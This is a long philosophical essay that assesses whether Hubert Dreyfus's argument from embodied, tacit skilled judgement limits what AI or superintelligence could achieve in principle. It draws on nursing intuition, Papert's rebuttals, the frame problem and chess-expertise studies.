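# Does embodied skilled judgement limit what artificial systems can in principle achieve?

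## What does the argument claim, and what would it have to prove?

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who argued, from 1965 onwards, that human intelligence rests on bodily skill and on a familiarity with the world that nobody could write down as rules. He concluded that the artificial intelligence (AI) research of his day was bound to stall. Later writers have extended the argument to machines in general. If it applies that widely, it may also seem to rule out superintelligence, a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost all intellectual work.

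Nursing offers an everyday example of this skill. Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit could identify infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The psychologists Kahneman and Klein (2009) describe the case in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*. When two researchers asked the nurses how they did it, they could not say at first. But when the researchers questioned them closely about particular incidents, the nurses described a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

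Nurses on other wards report much the same thing. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, cite a hospital where nurses' worry, without any measured sign, prompted nearly a quarter of calls to the rapid response team, which attends patients in sudden decline. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, sorted the triggers of such worry described in 18 studies into ten indicators. Most are signs such as laboured breathing, agitation or new pain, but one is "knowing without a rationale". Douw and colleagues add that it was still unclear whether letting nurses call for help on worry alone improves patients' outcomes, so the skill is real in some cases but its overall reliability is uncertain.

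### The terms

The nurse has skilled judgement, which is a practised person's ability to see what a situation calls for without working it out from stated rules. It draws on tacit knowledge, which a person uses but cannot fully put into words. Klein (2011), in *Insight*, remarks that intuitions feel magical because people cannot trace where they came from, although accumulated experience produces them. The word "cannot" is ambiguous here. The neonatal nurses were able to describe some of their cues when questioned patiently, so part of what they knew was merely unspoken. For Dreyfus's argument to succeed, there must be some tacit knowledge that no amount of interviewing would turn into rules.

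Background understanding is the mostly unstated familiarity with things, people and situations that lets a person see what matters. It is broader than any one skill. In an example from Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), chess players ignore the weight of the pieces without first considering whether it matters. A nurse at a cot ignores the colour of the curtains in the same way.

Embodiment means having a body that senses, moves, has needs and can be harmed, and whose form shapes what the agent notices and does. Dreyfus did not think that wheels and a mechanical arm would give a computer such a body.

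Formal symbol manipulation is the processing of symbols by their form alone. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, gives the example of the word "dog", which neither looks like a dog nor has any intrinsic connection to one. A computer can process the word correctly without understanding what it means. Symbolic AI, also called "good old-fashioned AI", represents the world in explicit symbols like this and reasons with them using programmed rules. A program for a hospital ward might contain several thousand rules such as "if the temperature is high and the pulse is rising, suspect infection".

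Computation is a wider notion. A digital computer moves through discrete states, and a result is computable if some step-by-step procedure could produce it, whether or not anyone can state that procedure. Symbolic programs compute, and so does a weather simulation. The simulation's rules concern pressure and temperature at points on a grid, and they can produce storms even if none of them mentions a storm. So a machine can follow rules, in the sense that a procedure fixes each of its steps, without following any rules *about* the subject it is dealing with. Much of the dispute over Dreyfus depends on which of these two senses of "rule" a writer means.

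Superintelligence is defined by what a system does, however it does it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has listed the powers such a system might have, but the idea was already in circulation when Dreyfus wrote. Dreyfus quotes Marvin Minsky, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who foresaw machines improving their own ability to solve problems in a "spiral of acceleration" that might be hard to restrain. Dreyfus replied that people on both sides had skipped the preliminary question of whether machines could manage even elementary skills, such as reading simple sentences and recognising patterns.

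### Three philosophers behind the argument

Dreyfus based much of his case on the work of three twentieth-century European philosophers, and he took something fairly specific from each.

Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) argued that people encounter things as already meaningful. In Brey's example, a carpenter at work encounters a hammer as something to hammer with, but during a break-in might encounter it as a weapon. The carpenter doesn't first register a neutral object and then work out its use in either case.

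The argument takes its account of the body from Maurice Merleau-Ponty (1908–1961), who held that perceiving is itself a bodily skill. To feel silk, for example, a person must know how to move a hand across it and what to expect. Such a skill carries over from one part of the body to another, so a person can recognise a rough surface by hand, by foot or even by eye. Dreyfus concluded that people do this without comparing lists of features.

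In his later work, Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) questioned whether rules could explain how people use language. Dreyfus quotes his remark that people do not generally speak according to strict rules and did not learn to speak through them. Dreyfus also raises a worry often associated with Wittgenstein, that a rule does not determine when and how to apply it, so at some point something other than another rule must.

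### Three claims of different strength

People use "Dreyfus's argument" to refer to several different conclusions. The most modest is that symbolic AI cannot capture skilled judgement. Someone who accepts this can still expect a different kind of program to succeed. To prove it, one would have to show that people's background understanding cannot be stated in explicit symbols and rules, and that symbolic programs fail without that understanding.

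A bolder claim is that digital computers cannot reproduce skilled judgement in practice, whatever the method. Dreyfus made this claim in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. He accepted, however, that the brain is a physical thing that obeys physics and chemistry. If mathematics can describe physical processes, he reasoned, then a digital computer with enough memory and time could solve the equations for a brain and so simulate it. He objected that nobody knew the equations, and that solving them for even the simplest reaction would take a prohibitive amount of time. Faster machines, better neuroscience or a short cut that avoids simulating the brain could each remove this practical limit.

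The strongest claim is that no artificial system could ever have skilled judgement. This would be a limit in principle, meaning that no amount of time, money, data or engineering could remove it. An argument for such a limit has to cover machines that nobody has yet designed, so a list of failed programs cannot prove it. Dreyfus did not hold this view. In 1972 he wrote that he saw no reason in principle why one could not build an artificial embodied agent from components sufficiently like those of a human being. He looked ahead to "nondigital automata" that might one day cope with the everyday world. He also left open whether a computer could start out like a child and learn to be intelligent, saying that the question went beyond the psychology and computing of the time.

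Dreyfus does not always distinguish these claims. In the conclusion of the 1972 book he calls the human way of being in a situation "unprogrammable in principle using presently conceivable techniques". "In principle" implies a permanent barrier, but "presently conceivable techniques" limits the claim to what was conceivable in 1972. One could also hold a position between the second claim and the third, that no *digital* computer could do it even in principle but some other artefact might. His 1965 concession counts against that position. He noted there that the concession might fail if the body turned out to play a crucial role in intelligence, but a body is also a physical thing, so his reasoning about the brain would seem to apply to it as well.

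### Doing the task and understanding it

Each of the three claims can also be about either performance or understanding. A program might call the rapid response team to the right patients at the right time, as the skilled nurse does, yet have no grasp of what illness is.

Dreyfus drew a version of this distinction in 1965, using a visual illusion in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. If a chemical solution settled into equilibrium in a way that duplicated the illusion, a digital computer could reach the same result by solving the equations that describe the settling, but the chemical solution itself would solve no equations. Matching a process's output therefore does not prove that the process has been copied. Dreyfus accordingly separated researchers who wanted to simulate human thinking from those who wanted only intelligent behaviour. He admitted that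 his criticism of the first group left the weaker ambition of the second untouched, so he needed further arguments against the second group.

Brey finds the same division in the assumptions that Dreyfus attributed to symbolic AI. One, about psychology, is that people think by manipulating symbols according to formal rules. Another, about knowledge, is that context-independent formal rules could express whatever people understand. If the first were false and the second true, a computer could still reproduce intelligent behaviour by a process that human minds don't use.

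Superintelligence is defined only by performance. If machines never understand anything as people do, a superintelligence would lack human understanding, but that would not settle whether one could exist. The missing understanding limits performance only if it makes machines fail at some task. Dreyfus thought it would, because he expected programs without background understanding to break down wherever the relevant facts are not fixed in advance, such as when caring for a patient rather than playing noughts and crosses. The behaviour of machines can count for or against this prediction.

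### From skill to superintelligence

Laid out in steps, the route from Dreyfus's starting point to a limit on superintelligence looks like this:

1. Skilled judgement is not rule-following, and no set of stated rules would reproduce it.
2. Machines can only follow stated rules.
3. Therefore no machine can reproduce skilled judgement.
4. Superhuman performance requires human-like judgement.
5. Therefore no machine can be superintelligent.

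The opening premise claims both that experts do not consult rules and that no rules would achieve the same result. Evidence for the first claim does not automatically support the second. Neonatal nurses who cannot explain their judgements are some evidence for the first. They are weaker evidence for the second, because researchers did extract cues from them, and a later team turned the findings into a training programme for new nurses. Dreyfus himself allowed that science may describe a skilled performance by rules that play no part in producing it.

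The premise that machines can only follow stated rules can be read in either sense of "rule". If it means that a procedure fixes each step, it is true of an ordinary digital computer, but the third line no longer follows, because the rules need not be about patients. If it means that somebody must first put the skill into words, the third line does follow, but the premise becomes a substantive claim about how people can build machines. Seymour Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT, made a related complaint early on. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm would work as a reason to believe that no algorithm could.

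A recent hospital study shows that a model can make use of nurses' concern about a patient without the nurses having to explain it. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) used records from American intensive care units to predict, twelve hours ahead, which patients would die or suffer cardiac arrest. A standard score based on vital signs caught 24% of these patients, and 12% of its alarms were correct. A simple statistical model that also counted how often nurses had recorded observations caught 28%, and 26% of its alarms were correct. But the model does not have a nurse's skill, because it relies on nurses who have already looked at the patient and decided to look again. Some of the extra recording may also reflect hospital protocol more than worry.

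A defender of the argument could concede that a machine can learn without anyone stating the rules, but maintain that it cannot acquire background understanding because it has no body, no needs and nothing at stake. This claim about embodiment would replace the premise about stated rules and would need its own evidence.

The premise that superhuman performance requires human-like judgement gets the least attention, perhaps because people need judgement to run a ward or a company, and anything that did so better would seem to need more of it. But in 1965 Dreyfus asked whether the speed and accuracy of computers might let them "bludgeon through" where human beings use more elegant techniques, and answered that only experiment could show how far this would go. The premise may also hold for some kinds of work and fail for others. The argument would then rule out only some abilities, and a machine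 that lacked them might fall short of the definition of superintelligence while still exceeding every human being at, say, mathematics.

Each premise could be false even if the others were true, so each needs to be tested separately, starting with Dreyfus's reasons for thinking that judgement cannot be reduced to rules.

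## Why did Dreyfus think judgement could not be written down as rules?

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon University, whom Dreyfus had criticised by name, gave the best-known statement of the view he was attacking. They had written some of the first programs that proved theorems and played chess. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), they proposed that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

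A physical symbol system is a machine that stores physical patterns called symbols, combines them into expressions, and creates, changes, copies and deletes those expressions. An expression stands for something in the world if the system can use it to affect that thing or to behave in a way that depends on that thing. In a program for a hospital ward, for example, the expression "bed 4: 39°C" stands for a patient's temperature if the program's advice depends on that temperature.

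Newell and Simon used "necessary" to mean that anything with general intelligence will turn out on analysis to be a physical symbol system. They used "sufficient" to mean that one could organise any large enough physical symbol system to be generally intelligent. They presented this as an empirical hypothesis and accepted that it might be false.

Newell and Simon claimed that manipulating symbols is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. They put the claim in this form ten years after Dreyfus's first report, but much the same idea had guided the programs he examined there. Evidence that people think without operating on symbols would count only against necessity. To refute sufficiency, Dreyfus had to show that no arrangement of symbols and rules would ever produce general intelligence.

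### What people did that programs did not

In his 1965 report, Dreyfus described three abilities he thought people had and digital computers lacked. He arrived at them partly by comparing records of people thinking aloud with the steps programs took on similar problems.

One is fringe consciousness, a vague awareness of things that a person is not attending to but that still affect how other things look. Dreyfus's main example is a chess player who reported noticing that his opponent's rook was undefended, then working through ways to exploit it. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw estimated that a player considers well under a hundred positions before a move, and this player still had many to consider after he saw the rook. Dreyfus concluded that cues from all over the board had made that area look promising, because the player could not have found the undefended rook by checking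 each piece and its possible defenders in turn.

Dreyfus asked why the player, if he had unconsciously checked every piece, would then switch to slow, conscious calculation halfway through. If the unconscious search was fast and accurate, it could have continued until the best move came to mind. If it was inadequate, it is hard to see how doing the same thing consciously would help. This is a good reason to think that noticing differs from deliberate search. But a program need not work by search, so another kind of program might still be able to notice.

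Another ability is telling what is essential to a problem from what is not. Newell, Shaw and Simon's General Problem Solver tackled logic puzzles by repeatedly reducing the difference between its current expression and the target expression. To help it plan, they divided its twelve permitted operations into eight "essential" ones, such as turning "P or P" into "P", and four "inessential" ones, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P". Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had drawn this distinction themselves before the program started, and in his view this was the part that required insight.

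Dreyfus called the remaining ability "ambiguity tolerance". "Stand near me" might mean pressing up close when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, or standing a mile away when one scientist says it to another at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The listener makes the phrase exact enough for the purpose, though never completely exact. Dreyfus also borrowed an example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation. In a story about a child looking for his toy box, readers come to the sentence "The box was in the pen." They know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen, so they hardly notice the other meaning. Bar-Hillel thought that no imaginable program could make this choice except by a trick that would fail on the next sentence.

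The philosopher Bernard Williams, who reviewed *What Computers Can't Do* for The New York Review of Books in 1973, doubted that such a list explained anything. He wrote that solving a complex problem already consists in telling the essential from the inessential, so saying that machines cannot do this is just saying that they cannot solve the problem. Williams allowed that a machine might never have the experience of a position "organising itself" around a promising move, but he saw little reason to think it would need that experience to play well. If he is right, the three abilities describe what a program has to achieve, and Dreyfus still had to explain why rules could not achieve it.

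### Four areas of activity and a game of chess

Dreyfus used the three abilities to sort intelligent activity into four areas and to forecast how computers would do in each.

| Area | Examples | What Dreyfus expected of digital computers |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context are irrelevant | Memorising nonsense syllables; translating word by word from a dictionary | Success |
| Non-formal: meaning and context matter, and nobody has made them explicit | Guessing riddles; translating ordinary language; recognising distorted patterns | Failure |
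| Simple formal: fixed rules, and few enough possibilities to calculate | Noughts and crosses; draughts | Success |
| Complex formal: fixed rules, but too many possibilities to calculate | Chess; go | Limited success |

Nursing a sick infant would count as non-formal, as would most of everyday life. Chess is a less obvious case because its rules are completely explicit. But a player cannot work through every possible line of play, so Dreyfus thought that playing well in practice also required the human abilities.

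Dreyfus treated draughts differently from chess because he believed a draughts program could explore all possibilities "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". In a draft memo of January 1968, Papert replied that this was impossible if Dreyfus meant it generally. Papert took the average number of legal moves to be about seven in draughts and thirty in chess, so looking *n* moves ahead means examining about 7ⁿ lines of play in draughts and 30ⁿ in chess. Twenty moves of draughts would produce about 80 quadrillion lines, which would take some 2,500 years to examine at a million lines per second. So draughts programs could not calculate everything either, and the two games differed only in degree.

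One of Papert's general complaints was that Dreyfus ignored quantity. Dreyfus asked whether computers could play chess, when the useful question was how well a computer of a given size could play. He drew conclusions about all digital computers from the small machines of the 1950s and early 1960s without asking what a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play a chess program that Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT, and Dreyfus lost heavily. A newsletter for AI researchers then printed the game, adding only a phrase from the 1965 report: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". According to Papert, Dreyfus objected that this misquoted him. He had described existing programs and made no prediction.

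He was right about that sentence, which is in the present tense and ends a survey of existing chess programs. But Dreyfus did make forecasts elsewhere in the report. He wrote that the limit of what computers could do might be near, and that programmers who tackled chess with shortcuts borrowed from everyday judgement were "doomed to failure". Greenblatt's program, which beat him, used roughly this type of shortcut, a routine that picked out plausible moves for further study.

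Papert thought the game left Dreyfus in a dilemma. If Dreyfus dismissed the program because it was not a world champion, then his "near" boundary lay beyond the reach of most human players. If he accepted it as an advance, then the evidence he had used to locate the boundary was unreliable. The game has less bearing on the non-formal area. Dreyfus had said that the limits on chess were only practical, because somebody has already fixed everything that can matter on a chessboard.

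### Four assumptions

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus argued that AI researchers stayed confident, even though their programs kept stalling, because they took four assumptions for granted. He thought they should have treated each one as a hypothesis.

The biological assumption is that the brain processes information in discrete steps, using something like on/off switches. Neurons do fire in all-or-nothing pulses, but Dreyfus argued that this does not make the brain a digital computer, because the information may be carried by the rate of firing, which varies continuously. He added that even a brain made of switches might be a randomly connected network with no program like those Simon wrote.

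Dreyfus thought the psychological assumption, that people think by applying formal rules, owed much of its appeal to an ambiguity in the word "information". In Claude Shannon's 1948 mathematical theory, a bit records which of two equally likely alternatives someone has chosen, whatever the alternatives mean. A sensible message and a string of nonsense can therefore contain the same amount of information. People process information in the everyday sense, by taking account of what things mean, but this is not evidence that they run a program.

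A symbolic program could succeed even if both of these assumptions were false, so the epistemological assumption, that formal rules can express whatever people understand, matters more for engineering. The ontological assumption goes further, holding that everything in the world relevant to intelligent behaviour can be broken down into facts that are independent of one another and of any situation. Dreyfus later used the example of a hammer to explain what he thought was wrong with this. A programmer can record that a hammer's function is hammering, but the record leaves out nails, the purpose of building things and the skill of using the tool. Adding each of these as a further fact only gives the program more items whose importance it has to work out.

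The mathematician Alan Turing had replied to an argument of this type in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in 1950. The argument was that people cannot be machines because no set of rules tells them what to do in every circumstance. A driver may know what to do at a red light and at a green one, but not when a faulty signal shows both. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can consciously follow ("stop if you see red lights"), from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature applied to a human body ("if you pinch him he will squeak"). Even if there is no complete set of rules of conduct, there may be a complete set of laws of behaviour. Turing added that people could find such laws only through scientific observation, and that no failed search would justify saying they did not exist.

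Dreyfus conceded that physical laws govern the brain, but he held that equations describing a person's brain chemistry are not what that person knows. The equations for a nurse's brain would describe ions and voltages, not infection. This is a fair defence of the claim that her judgement is not a set of rules about infection. But it does not show that a machine following some other kind of rule would lack her skill, and there may be many kinds of rule between those a person consciously follows and those that describe brain chemistry.

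### A rule for every rule

Dreyfus's main argument against writing judgement down as rules develops a worry associated with Wittgenstein, that a rule does not determine when it applies. For example, the ward program has a rule that a high temperature and a rising pulse suggest infection. But an infant may also be hot because the incubator is too warm, so the programmer adds the condition that the incubator is at the right temperature. That temperature depends on the infant's age and weight, and the reading is worthless if the sensor has slipped. The programmer now needs a rule for recognising a slipped sensor, which will have exceptions too. Whatever rule the programmer adds, someone or something must still judge whether it applies to the case.

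Dreyfus found the same pattern in Simon's hope that the General Problem Solver would learn to improve its own methods. Planning how to solve a messy, real-life problem requires knowing which facts matter and which operations are essential. If a programmer does not supply this knowledge, the program needs a higher-level planning program to work it out. Working it out is also a messy problem, so it requires another planner above that one.

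Minsky later tried to deal with relevance with what he called frames. A frame describes a typical situation, such as a birthday party, by listing the facts that normally matter there and filling in default values for anything unknown. A program with the birthday frame might assume there was a cake even if nobody had mentioned one. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, objected that the program first has to recognise that it is dealing with a birthday party. To do that, it would need another frame that picks out the features that identify a situation, and then some way to determine that this second frame was the right one to use.

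A programmer can always stop such a regress by giving the program a fixed procedure, such as choosing whichever frame matches the most known facts. The program would follow that procedure without consulting a further rule, just as a computer carries out its most basic instructions without looking up how. So the regress does not show that a symbolic program must run for ever. Dreyfus needs the further claim that no fixed procedure of this kind would choose well outside the situations its programmer had prepared for, and only experience with programs can support that claim.

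Dreyfus also argued that working out meaning from context is circular. The meaning of a word depends on its context, but the context consists largely of other words, whose meanings depend on it in turn. A computer would therefore need to know what the other words meant before it could work out the meaning of any one of them. Papert answered with an example from school algebra. In the equations *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99, the value of each unknown depends on the other, but the two equations together give *x* = 100 and *y* = 1. Programmers also routinely define things in terms of themselves. The factorial of a number is that number times the factorial of the number below it, and the factorial of 0 is 1. To find the factorial of 3, a program works down through 2 and 1 to 0, where it has an answer, and then works back up.

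Papert's examples show that mutual dependence is not a barrier in itself. But they work because someone has written down the equations or supplied the value at which the chain stops. Dreyfus argued that nobody could do the equivalent for everyday situations.

People manage to apply rules, so something must stop the regress for them. Dreyfus followed Wittgenstein in holding that it stops in shared human practice, where people simply go on in a certain way without consulting anything further. In his review, Williams accepted that there are such facts about how people go on, but he saw no reason why science could not explain them. If it could, Dreyfus had not said why a programmer could not build them, or some weaker version of them, into a machine.

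The American philosopher John Searle developed a similar idea, which he called the Background. It consists of the abilities and know-how that let people understand words and thoughts, and that are not themselves thoughts. "Cut" has the same literal meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", but a person who stabbed the lawn with a knife or ran a mower over the cake would have misunderstood the request. A longer instruction could spell out the right sort of cutting, but the listener would need the Background to understand that instruction too. Searle also regarded the Background as a product of the brain, so his argument does not support the idea that it is beyond explanation, although it does suggest that a longer list of statements would not capture it.

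### Betting on a horse

Dreyfus's example of a bet at the races combines these difficulties. When people choose a horse, he wrote, they can usually consider just its age, its jockey and its past performance. A machine restricted to those facts might do fairly well, and Dreyfus allowed that it might even beat the average handicapper (a person who forecasts races). But sometimes another fact decides the result, such as the horse being allergic to goldenrod, a weed growing near the track, or the jockey having just quarrelled with the owner.

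Dreyfus considered how a machine could deal with such possibilities. If it examined every fact that might be relevant, it would never finish, because there is no end to what might matter. If it ignored all but a few kinds of fact, it would sometimes miss the one that decided the race. It could also sample neglected factors at random, but then someone would have to give it a list of them, or at least of the classes they fall into, and nobody could complete that list. Dreyfus thought people avoid the problem by keeping all these possibilities on the fringes of consciousness.

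Dreyfus had concluded that a machine that left factors out would "sometimes be incapable of performing as well as an intelligent human". Papert objected that human bettors miss things too, so the same is true of every person who is not superhumanly quick and well informed. He accused Dreyfus of using "intelligence" in its ordinary sense when criticising actual programs, but using it in his proof that machines cannot be intelligent to mean an infallible grasp of an unlimited number of facts, which people do not have either.

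Papert's objection defeats the argument as Dreyfus stated it. Someone who has never heard that horses can have allergies does not have goldenrod on the fringe of their consciousness, and will lose the same bet as the machine. But a more modest version of the argument survives. If a stranger at the track mentions that the horse is wheezing near the goldenrod, an ordinary bettor can see at once that this matters, even if it has never come up before. A symbolic program with no entry for allergies cannot use the remark.

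This is close to the frame problem, which Dreyfus described as one version of the problem of relevance. The frame problem is how a system with many stored facts can determine which are relevant, and which need updating, when something changes. (Despite the name, it isn't specifically about Minsky's frames.) Suppose a betting program stores ten thousand facts about Saturday's races and is then told about the jockey's quarrel. It should reconsider whether he will ride and how hard, but not the horse's age or the length of the course. If the owner is also the trainer's brother, it might have to reconsider the trainer's other horses too.

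There are two difficulties here, and Papert answers one better than the other. One is that searching takes time, and Dreyfus often wrote as if a computer had to go through its whole list one item at a time. Papert thought Dreyfus typically considered one obvious method, saw that it failed, and concluded that every method would fail. People don't look up a telephone number by reading the directory from the beginning, and a program doesn't have to either. It can search an alphabetical list of a million names in about twenty steps by repeatedly checking the middle of the remaining part and discarding the wrong half.

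But alphabetical order helps only someone who already knows which name to look for. The betting program has to find whatever the quarrel affects, and no one had ordered facts by how they might bear on one another. A fast enough computer could compare the quarrel with all ten thousand facts in a moment, but it would still need a test for whether the quarrel affected each one. Papert's point about method still applies, since the lack of such a test in 1968 did not prove that nobody could write one.

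Papert used an example to show how unreliable Dreyfus's judgements about what machines could not do could be. Dreyfus had argued that a machine scanning a picture point by point would be immune to the illusion of the two lines with arrowheads. Papert reported that some existing programs were already subject to an illusion in the same direction, because they had to examine the space around a line to identify it, and what was in that space could cause errors.

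### The damage to symbolic AI

Dreyfus's case is most convincing against attempts to write down in advance the facts and rules of everyday understanding, including the rules for what is relevant when. Symbolic programs of the 1960s and early 1970s often worked well in "micro-worlds", artificial settings where the programmer had already decided which few features could matter. Researchers expected to extend the same techniques to common sense. Dreyfus wrote in 2007 that no successful follow-up had appeared and that the frame problem was still unsolved.

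Papert had offered another explanation for the early disappointments. He said the experiments were tiny, and that most had taken less programming effort than a new programming language. If intelligence depends on having a great deal of knowledge, a small program will be stupid even if the approach is sound. In 1968 no one could tell from the evidence whether the project was too small or the approach itself was wrong. Dreyfus's explanation deserved more weight the longer that larger efforts continued without finding a general solution.

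In *AI prediction case study 2*, a later assessment of Dreyfus's forecasts, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh judged that he had been right about the cycle of early success and disappointment and about the trouble that ambiguity would cause, and often "right for the right reasons". They thought he was wrong to suggest that computers were near their limit and that further progress would need non-digital machines. Digital computers went on to beat every human chess player, translate most passages at least intelligibly, and win at *Jeopardy!*, a quiz show full of wordplay. They wrote that Dreyfus had not foreseen that researchers would find new methods for the problems he had identified.

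Dreyfus's argument does not rule out such methods. Newell and Simon said their hypothesis went far beyond the familiar claim that a universal computer can carry out any computation someone can specify. So one can reject the idea that intelligence consists in manipulating symbols for jockeys and allergies, and still think a digital computer could pick winners without such symbols, much as a weather simulation produces storms without a rule about storms.

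In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that the only way to make a computer understand a natural language was to program it to learn about the world. He argued that this would not avoid the problem, because learning a language already requires the three human abilities. But the regress does not support that conclusion. It shows how hard it is for a programmer to state everything that bears on a judgement, and a system that learns from examples may pick up some of it without anyone stating it.

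## Do human experts really judge without rules or reasoning?

Dreyfus's attack on programmed rules rested partly on the claim that skilled people do not follow such rules, even unconsciously. He developed this claim with his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), they argued that beginners use rules and become experts by giving them up.

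### From novice to expert

The brothers divided this progress into five stages. Stuart Dreyfus (2004) illustrates them with driving in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*. A novice driver learns rules about things anyone can recognise without knowing how to drive. One such rule is to change to second gear when the speedometer needle reaches 10. The rule is the same in all circumstances, so a novice who follows it on a steep hill may stall.

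An advanced beginner driver has heard enough engines to recognise when one is racing or straining, and changes up a gear when it races and down when it strains. Stuart Dreyfus thinks no list of features could adequately define these sounds, so drivers have to learn to recognise them from examples.

A competent driver notices more than she can deal with, so she has to choose a plan that determines what she pays attention to. Leaving the motorway on a curve, she may attend to her speed and ignore the gears. She considers the road surface and how much of a hurry she is in, decides that she is going too fast, and chooses between easing off the accelerator and braking. Nobody could give her a rule for picking the right plan in every situation, so she feels responsible for the result, relieved if it goes well and regretful if it goes badly. Stuart Dreyfus thinks people need these feelings to improve.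 He cites Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, in which trainees who stayed detached stopped developing.

A proficient driver approaching a bend in the rain feels at once that she is going too fast, but still has to work out what to do. An expert automatically lifts her foot off the accelerator and brakes by the right amount. Stuart Dreyfus writes that an expert normally "does not even think". He attributes this ability to the expert's brain having gradually split situations that used to look alike into smaller classes, each with its own response.

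The psychologists Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition* (2009), found the evidence for this model thin. The Dreyfus brothers relied mostly on anecdotes and on readers' own experience, although Benner's interviews and observations gave some direct support. People can also be expert in one part of a field and hesitant in another, which makes it hard to assign them to a single stage. And physicists do not seem to move from abstract rules to concrete situations as drivers do, because novices go by a problem's surface details and experts by its underlying principles.

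### Playing chess while adding numbers

The brothers also tested whether an expert needs time to think. They asked Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, to play at five seconds a move while adding numbers that he heard at about one per second. His opponent was a slightly weaker master. Kaplan "more than held his own" over a series of games. Stuart Dreyfus concluded that Kaplan could play fluid, coordinated chess without time to see problems or construct plans. He compared Kaplan to a politician who recognises thousands of faces in receiving lines.

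If the adding really took up all of Kaplan's attention, this one case shows that strong chess does not always require conscious deliberation. But Gobet and Chassy point out that the brothers did not report how far apart the two players were in strength, or how well Kaplan played without the adding. He might have played much worse than usual and still beaten a weaker player who was also short of time. Gobet and Chassy cite larger, controlled experiments by Robbins and colleagues, in which players chose substantially worse moves when a second task occupied the part of working memory that directs attention. Those experiments used tactical positions, which demand exact calculation, but nearly every master game contains such positions.

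Even a flawless result would have been evidence only about conscious reasoning. If Kaplan's brain had been unconsciously applying rules or searching through moves, adding numbers might not have interfered with it.

*The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) uses a larger sample, taken from records of blitz chess, in which players have five minutes for the whole game and little chance to look ahead. Burns reasoned that if fast recognition explains much of the difference between strong and weak players, people who are good at ordinary chess should be good at blitz too. Burns found that they were, and according to Gobet and Chassy, blitz results shared 81% of their variance with ordinary ratings, a correlation of 0.9.

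But a correlation shows only that players keep roughly the same order at speed. It doesn't measure how much worse they all play. When Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played several strong opponents at once, and so had less time for each move, his results fell by about 100 rating points, enough to drop him from first in the world to around tenth. Recognition may therefore account for most of the difference between players, even though extra thought improves everyone's moves.

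Stuart Dreyfus has protested that he and his brother never denied that experts sometimes reason. In *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's "The Future of Expertise"* (2018), he and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse point to a section of the brothers' 1986 book on "deliberative rationality", which describes what experts do when they are unsure how to act. A chess master, for example, may work through a sequence of moves and then judge the resulting position intuitively. Dreyfus had argued in 1982 that such calculation is not crucial, because strong masters still play at expert level with ten seconds a move. He also thought chess was a special case, since a player can picture a future position as completely as the present one.

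The protest is fair, but it limits the brothers' claim to how experts act in normal situations. People often need an expert most when something unusual happens, such as when a patient's symptoms fit no familiar illness.

### What a chess master sees

Herbert Simon, whose theory of intelligence Dreyfus attacked for years, agreed with him that experts often see the right move at once, but thought that the recognition of stored patterns could explain it. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. In middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with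 real positions. Later experiments found that strong players keep a small advantage even on random boards. The master's advantage was therefore mainly in remembering arrangements that make sense in chess.

Chase and Simon proposed that chess players remember positions in "chunks", familiar groups of pieces stored as units. To find where chunks began and ended, they also had the players copy a position that stayed in view. After a single glance, players usually placed successive pieces within two seconds of each other, so the researchers treated longer pauses in the memory task as boundaries. The master's first chunk in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. Of 77 chunks the master recalled, 60 were of three familiar kinds: chains of pawns, castled kings with their defenders, and clusters of pieces of the same colour.

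Chase and Simon had expected all three players to recall about the same number of chunks, but the master recalled 7.7 on average and the beginner 5.3. They suggested that the master might organise chunks into larger structures, or fill in some pieces from his general knowledge of chess.

In Simon's theory, a player stores many patterns together with actions, such as considering a bishop sacrifice against a certain arrangement of pawns. The player may have needed slow analysis to find the move the first time, but later, recognising the pattern is enough to bring it to mind. Kahneman and Klein cite Chase and Simon's estimate that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Stuart Dreyfus writes of roughly 100,000 types of position, so the two sides agree on how much there is to recognise.

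Simon and the Dreyfus brothers disagree about how recognition works. The brothers objected that a position contains several chunks, which would suggest several moves, and that Simon had not explained how a player settles on one. They held that a master responds to the position as "an unanalyzable whole". The memory data are evidence against a strict reading of this, because the master rebuilt boards in bursts of a few pieces. In another set of nine positions, he recognised the games that four came from, yet he recalled those four only slightly better than the rest (83% against 79%). However, these results come from one master doing a memory task, and he may take in a position differently when he has to choose a move.

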